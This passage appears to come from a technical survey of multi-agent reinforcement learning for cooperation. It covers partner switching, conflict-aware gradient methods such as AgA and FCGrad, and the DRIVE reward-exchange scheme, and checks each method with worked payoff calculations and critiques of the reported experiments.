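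Cooperation did not always fall when links changed more slowly. The cooperation rate was about 40% with one decision about a link per hundred games, but about 95% with one per thousand. Fan and colleagues attribute the higher rate to agents ending up with very few links, which earlier work had found to favour cooperation.

How much leaving helps also depends on the game. Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, in *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), studied 1,000 agents who learned when to cut links but chose their actions by imitating successful neighbours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, out-for-tat spread and everyone cooperated if links changed quickly enough. When most agents were defectors, however, many stayed with their partners because a replacement would probably defect too. In the most extreme version of Chicken, cooperation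 levelled off at around 80%, because a cooperator earned the same from a defector as from another cooperator and so had no reason to leave.

Agents also need to know how possible partners behave. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) had 30 agents choose partners who could not refuse. When agents remembered only what others had done to them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. This rose to just over 40% when the chosen agent also learned from the encounter, and to over 90% when one randomly chosen outsider watched each game as well. Agents therefore need to observe some games besides their own, but not all of them.

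### When switching helps

An interaction has to last long enough for the agent to detect defection and still benefit from responding to it. If an agent in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma needs m rounds to notice a constant defector, it earns 10 − m and the defector earns 10 + 4m. Reciprocating then earns more than defecting only if the share of reciprocators exceeds m/(20 − 3m). This threshold is about 6% for a delay of one round, 27% for three and 50% for four. With a delay of five rounds, reciprocating never earns more. A less accurate signal that arrives early can therefore be more useful than an accurate one that arrives late.

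The agent also needs a fallback that protects it. In the Stag Hunt, hunting hares guarantees a payoff of at least 2. But in Chicken, defecting against a defector earns nothing. Over ten rounds against a partner who never swerves, tit-for-tat earns a total of 1, while always swerving earns 10. Retaliation in Chicken is worthwhile only if it changes what the partner does. In larger groups, defection may also hurt cooperators. If one of five players in a public goods game stops contributing in response to a free-rider, each of the three other contributors loses as much as the free-rider does. Leaving or fining the free-rider avoids this.

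Finally, false alarms must be rare compared with real defections. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that permanently switches to defection gains 1 point per round against a real defector, but loses 2 per round if its partner would have gone on cooperating. Switching therefore raises its expected score only if real defectors cause more than two thirds of alarms. If a detector catches 90% of defectors and wrongly flags 5% of cooperators, more than 10% of partners must be defectors to meet this condition. Below that share, the agent does better with a stricter threshold, or with short punishments that let cooperation resume after a false alarm.

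## Changing the learning signal during training

An agent can keep one policy and change what it learns from, instead of switching between policies in response to a partner. A fixed mixture of own and team reward keeps the same weights throughout training, even though the two rewards sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. Some newer methods adjust the mixture at every update. Others adjust the payments between agents when the size of the rewards changes.

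### Testing for conflict

A policy gradient learner can calculate two gradients at every update, one for its own return and one for the collective return, the average of all agents' returns. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a small step along either gradient lowers the other return. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) defines conflict as a negative inner product. To check for conflict, an agent has to know everyone's rewards but not their policies.

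In a one-round game, an agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating, p, so the inner product is the product of two slopes. Independent learners follow the slope of their own return. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the partner's return changes with p at a rate of q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P). The collective slope is the average of this rate and the slope of the agent's own return.

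| | Slope of own return | Slope of collective return | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 − q | 1.5 − q | At every q |
| Stag Hunt | 3q − 2 | 3q − 0.5 | Only for q between 1/6 and 2/3 |
| Chicken | 1 − 2q | 2.5 − 2q | Only for q above 1/2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent always gains by cooperating less and the pair always gains if it cooperates more. The result of the test never changes, so it adds nothing to what the payoff table already shows. In the Stag Hunt, the result depends on the partner:

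| Partner's cooperation, q | Own slope | Collective slope | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.34 | No conflict, both favour the hare |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 | Conflict |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.76 | No conflict, both favour the stag |

Below 1/6, which is also the tipping point under equal sharing, both gradients point towards the worse equilibrium. Two agents that start there learn to hunt hares and get 2 each instead of 4. The test never detects a conflict in this region, although it is where the agents most need help. Untrained agents in a grid world may well start there, because they so rarely reach a moving stag together that q is effectively close to zero.

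The test can also miss a conflict when an agent faces several situations, because it sums over them. Suppose half of an agent's encounters are Prisoner's Dilemmas with a partner who cooperates half the time, and the other half are Stag Hunts with a partner who always cooperates. The agent has a separate probability of cooperating in each game. Its own slopes are −1.5 and 1, and the collective slopes are 1 and 2.5. Apart from a constant factor, the inner product is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the test detects no conflict. Yet if the agent gives the two gradients equal weight, it learns to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

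### Altruistic Gradient Adjustment

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, proposed a method called Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA). It does not use the conflict test. Instead, it adds the agents' own gradients to the collective one and uses the curvature of the collective objective to decide whether to add or subtract them. The method works with losses, which are negative returns, so agents move against the gradient. Each update has five steps:

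1. Calculate ξ, which contains the gradient of each agent's own loss with respect to that agent's parameters.
2. Calculate ξ_c, the gradient of the collective loss, such as the sum of the agents' losses.
3. Calculate h = H_c ξ_c, where H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss.
4. Choose the sign of λ so that it matches the sign of (ξ_c · h)(ξ · h + h · h). The designer sets only the size of λ.
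5. Move the parameters against ξ_c + λ(ξ + h).

For example, suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate half the time. For each agent, the collective gradient is −2, its own gradient is 1.5 and the curvature term is −4. Step 4 makes λ positive, so if its magnitude is 1, the total is −2 + 1.5 − 4 = −4.5. Agents move against the gradient, so both cooperate more.

Dividing all payoffs by 10 would divide the first two numbers by 10 and the curvature term by 100. The sum ξ + h would become 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, which favours defection. Step 4 would then make λ negative, and the agents would still learn to cooperate.

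For two identical agents with one probability each, step 4 always gives the adjustment the same sign as the collective gradient. AgA therefore moves them in the same direction as a team reward would. In the Stag Hunt, it leads to cooperation if their starting probabilities are above 1/6 and to defection if they are below, so it doesn't help in the region where the conflict test detects no conflict.

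Li and colleagues prove that near a fixed point (where the collective gradient is zero), the adjustment with the sign from step 4 pulls the update towards the point if it is stable and pushes it away if it is unstable. This does not prove that training converges from an arbitrary start, or that any agent's own return improves. The proof covers only very small values of λ, while most of the experiments used λ = 100.

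The first experiment was a public goods game in which two players could each contribute up to 1 unit. The game multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally. Each method had 100 updates and 50 random starts.

| Method | Total payoff (maximum 3) | Equality (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 2.32 | 0.92 |
| Selfishness-level bonus | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| Collective reward | 2.81 | 0.94 |
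| AgA | 2.90 | 0.96 |

The total payoff in this game is linear in the contributions, so it has no curvature with respect to them. If the parameters were the contributions themselves, h would be zero and AgA would have no advantage over training on the collective reward. Its higher score probably depends on how the policy's parameters translate into contributions. In a timing test, AgA needed fewer than half as many updates as collective training, but each update took 2.6 times as long, so its total running time was slightly longer, at 1,035 milliseconds compared with 910.

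In Clean Up with five agents, AgA reached a total reward of 105, about 56% more than the next best method, the selfishness-level bonus. In Commons Harvest, it earned about 34 more than social value orientation, which came second. These results are averages over three seeds. AgA's collective objective also included a term for equality, so some of the gain may come from that term rather than the gradient adjustment. Li and colleagues also built a StarCraft II battle in which each unit earned rewards for the damage it did itself and lost some if it died. AgA won 92.6% of these battles, well ahead of the other methods.

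A more informative comparison is between full AgA and a version that skips step 4 and so never changes the sign of λ. That version improved less later in training in both grid worlds and in StarCraft. This suggests that switching the sign helps, at least within this method.

### Projecting away the conflict

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, uses the conflict test directly and also tries to equalise returns. At every update, each agent does the following:

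1. Estimate the value of its own return and of the average return, and calculate a gradient for each, g_own and g_col.
2. If g_own · g_col is zero or positive, use the mixture (1 − β)g_own + βg_col.
3. If it is negative and the agent earns no more than the average, use its own gradient with the conflicting part removed, g_own − (g_own · g_col / ‖g_col‖²) g_col.
4. If it is negative and the agent earns more than the average, use the collective gradient with the conflicting part removed, g_col − (g_own · g_col / ‖g_own‖²) g_own.

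Removing the conflicting part, which is called projection, leaves a step at right angles to the other gradient. The table shows the result for an agent that plays equal numbers of Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a partner who cooperates half the time, and Stag Hunts, with a partner who cooperates 80% of the time.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Collective gradient | 1.0 | 1.9 |
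| Step if the agent earns no more than average | −1.34 | 0.70 |
| Step if the agent earns more than average | 0.54 | 2.02 |

An agent that has fallen behind defects more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and makes up for the group's loss by cooperating more in the Stag Hunt. An agent that is ahead cooperates more in both games, in proportions that leave its own return unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that if an agent's own return and the average return across agents are smooth functions of the parameters, and the step is small enough, the agent's update lowers neither. The proof considers one agent's update at a time. When an agent that is behind raises its own return without changing the average, the others' total return must fall by the same amount. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone gains when all agents update together.

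Their second theorem states that each agent's return converges to the average, so all agents end up with equal returns. It assumes that every agent uses FCGrad, that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that conflicts keep recurring as long as returns differ. These assumptions are not quite sufficient, because the proof also requires the projected step to stay well above zero. This requirement fails in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so projection removes the whole step and neither agent's policy changes. If one agent cooperates 20% of the time and the other 80%, they keep earning 3.84 and 0.84, although the gradients conflict at every update. Exact opposition is less likely in a neural network with thousands of parameters, but Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may not keep recurring in practice.

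FCGrad was tested with four seeds in SocialJax games modified to be less equal. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest, each with four agents, two agents started closer to the apples than the other two. In the Coin Game, 15 of every 16 coins were green. If both players collect only their own colour and miss nothing, the green player earns 0.94 per coin that appears and the red player 0.06. To equalise their returns, the red player has to take green coins that make up about 22% of all coins, and the green player loses 2 each time. Both then earn 0.28 and the total falls by 44%, which a designer who cares only about social welfare would not want.

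The next table gives the Gini coefficient of returns, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. The fixed mixture combines the two gradients with the same β as FCGrad but ignores conflicts. PCGrad, an older method from research on learning several tasks at once, also projects conflicting gradients, but then averages the results.

| Method | Coin Game | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
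|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Collective reward | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Commons Harvest, inequity aversion led to slightly more equal returns than FCGrad, but its agents collected little. In Clean Up, agents trained on the collective reward split into roles, with one collecting most of the apples and another mainly cleaning. FCGrad agents earned about the same average return, but it was divided much more evenly. AgA did poorly in this comparison and largely failed to learn Clean Up, although Li and colleagues had found that it had a large advantage there. The two teams used different numbers of agents, starting positions and training settings, and it is unclear which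 of these differences explains the conflicting results.

### When rewards drift

Rewards can also change during training while the type of game stays the same. For example, demand may rise, a sensor may wear out, or developers may move agents from a simulator to hardware. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where every reward r becomes cr + b, with c above zero. This keeps T, R, P and S in the same order, so greed and fear remain.

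Ordinary policy gradient learners can cope with such changes if they normalise their returns by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels out both c and b. But Altmann and colleagues point out that normalisation doesn't change the incentives, so independent learners still learn to defect.

Fixed payments can stop working when rewards grow. In MATE, an older method, agents acknowledge one another's cooperation with tokens worth a fixed amount x. In a two-player game, this changes R to R + 2x, S to S + x and T to T − x. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3, which are 1 and 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, x has to be at least 10.

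Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences between rewards instead. After every step of the game:

1. An agent whose outcome was at least as good as its value estimate had predicted sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward so far in the current batch of episodes, minus the reward it was sent.
3. Each agent takes its game reward, subtracts the lowest reply it gave and adds the lowest reply it received. It trains on the result.

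Suppose one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector sends its reward of 5, and its partner, which has averaged 0, replies with the difference, −5. The defector then trains on a reward of 0 and its partner on 5, which swaps T and S. R and P stay the same because the differences are zero when both players earn the same. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1. The same swap makes cooperation dominant in the Stag Hunt and Chicken.

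A first defection has a milder result. If the partner has averaged 3 so far, it replies with −2, and the defector trains on a reward of 3, the same as if it had cooperated. Defection earns less than cooperation only if the exploitation continues and lowers the partner's average. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that a single unlucky step would not set off a large transfer.

The following table shows how much more an agent gains from cooperating than from defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each pair applies when the partner cooperates, and the second when the partner defects. The DRIVE column assumes that exploitation continues.

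| Payoffs multiplied by | Fixed tokens, x = 1.5 | Equal sharing | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3, 1.4 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 | 3, 4 |
| 10 | −15.5, −8.5 | 5, 15 | 30, 40 |

Equal sharing is as robust to rescaling as DRIVE, because agents share a percentage of their rewards. In a two-player game, swapping T and S is the same as reward exchange with s = 0, where each agent trains on the other's reward. Rescaling doesn't affect the conflict test either, since multiplying both gradients by a positive number doesn't change the sign of their inner product. Fixed payments are therefore more vulnerable to drift in reward scale than fixed mixtures.

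Altmann and colleagues trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and Commons Harvest with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 batches. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well and were the most cooperative methods in the three grid-world settings. The researchers then changed the rewards in four ways during training:

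- **Linear growth** to five times the original size.
- **Exponential decay** to about 2% of it.
- **Growth in steps**, starting at ten times the original size.
- **A fading wave**, which brought the differences between rewards close to zero three times.

DRIVE was hardly affected by the first three. With the wave, cooperation dipped whenever the differences between rewards almost disappeared, and then recovered. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Commons Harvest with linear growth. LIO, in which agents learn to reward one another, maintained its performance in the four-player Coin Game but got worse elsewhere.

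The comparisons with MATE and inequity aversion are weaker than they look. MATE's token was worth 1, the minimum needed for the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma, so any growth in rewards made it too small. But MATE also did worse when rewards shrank, which this minimum can't explain because the token was then more than large enough. Oversized tokens may outweigh the game's own rewards. Inequity aversion was bound to fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any reward scale, because removing greed there requires a guilt weight above 1/3 and the researchers used 0.05. They did not test a team reward or any other fixed sharing of rewards.

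DRIVE's guarantees also require that all agents' rewards change in the same way. Suppose only the second player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma become ten times larger. If both cooperate, they earn 3 and 30, and both send requests. After the exchange, they train on 57 and −24. The second player would train on 0 if it kept defecting, so it learns to defect. Inequality between agents can therefore reverse DRIVE's effect, as it can with inequity aversion.

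### Switching compared with a fixed mixture

Comparing FCGrad with Kim and Sycara's fixed mixture is the most direct test of whether switching is worthwhile. FCGrad's outcomes were more equal in all three games, and its worst-off agent had higher returns. The difference in Clean Up was modest (0.223 compared with 0.266), and with four seeds it could be due to chance. Kim and Sycara used the same β for both methods (0.5 in the Coin Game, 0.7 in Clean Up and 0.8 in Commons Harvest) but report a search over β only for FCGrad, so the mixture might have done better if it had been tuned separately.

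Switching between shared and individual rewards helps most when the two conflict only some of the time. In the Stag Hunt, agents defect out of fear that the other will defect. Two agents that start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating need a shared reward only until each cooperates more than two thirds of the time. After that, their individual rewards are enough to keep them cooperating, and they no longer have to pick out their own contribution from a noisy average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents also defect out of greed, because they gain by exploiting a cooperator. They start defecting again as soon as the shared reward ends, so preventing defection requires a lasting change in incentives.

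FCGrad would not help the two agents in the one-round Stag Hunt. At 0.5 the gradients are exactly opposed, so neither agent changes its policy, whereas a fixed mixture with a weight above 1/3 on the collective gradient leads both to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gradients conflict in the same way throughout, so testing for conflict gains nothing, and a fixed weight above 0.8 makes cooperation dominant.

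Noise in the gradients can make the outcome worse by pushing the agent towards defection. Suppose an agent in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma has a partner who cooperates half the time. The true slopes are −1.5 and 1, and the agent estimates each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. In 20% of updates, the estimates have the same sign and the test wrongly finds no conflict. FCGrad changes the policy only in these updates. Both estimates favour defection in 15% of all updates and cooperation in 6%, so the agent gradually learns to defect. This happens even with β = 0.8, although a fixed mixture with the same weight would raise cooperation against this partner.

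Averaging the agent's estimates over nine updates before each test reduces the error rate from 20% to about 0.1%, provided that policies barely change during those updates. Averaging also limits oscillation, which is a risk for any rule that switches abruptly. FCGrad is such a rule, because it jumps from a mixture of two gradients to just one of them when the inner product crosses zero.

Switching strategies after a single bad round can cause oscillation. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025), players switched between Q-learning and conditional cooperation whenever they earned less than in the previous round. If the conditional cooperators were easily satisfied, cooperation was high but kept rising and falling, because Q-learners exploited the cooperators around them until cooperation collapsed, then went back to cooperating. These players switched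 their behaviour rather than their learning signal, but a learning signal that changed after a single bad round would be just as unstable.

Besides averaging, a designer can require a clear margin before switching in either direction, or change the weights gradually, as Stable Opponent Shaping does. Smaller steps also help. Kim and Sycara's second theorem requires steps to shrink as the gap between returns closes, and they steadily lowered the learning rate during training in their experiments.

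None of these measures protects an agent whose partner follows a different rule. Suppose an FCGrad agent in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma starts out cooperating with probability 0.5 and its partner always defects. The agent's probability of cooperating stays at 0.5, and it earns 0.5 on average, compared with the 1 it would have earned by defecting, while its partner earns 3.

DRIVE is safer in one respect. An agent whose partner sends no requests or replies trains on its own reward and learns to defect too, so it gets 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But DRIVE penalises a defector only if it takes part in the exchange. A defector that neither sends requests nor replies to them keeps the full 5 from exploiting a cooperator. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish agents that always defect and never send requests. In larger groups, even one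 honest neighbour can penalise a defector that sends requests.

Language-model agents can face the same problem without any training. In *OpenSocialJax*, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river when its four teammates were other models, and earned far less than it did in a team of copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained the most from the mixed team.

Changing the signal still requires tuning. FCGrad and the fixed reward of Wei and colleagues both needed a different setting for each game, and AgA needed a value for λ. Experiments have not yet shown whether grid-world agents would keep cooperating once a shared reward ends. Willis and colleagues only lowered the share of reward that agents keep during training, and one of their seeds became unstable when the share was very small. Raising the share again after agents have learned to cooperate would directly test whether cooperation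 lasts. Based on the payoffs, it should last in games with only fear and break down in games with greed.
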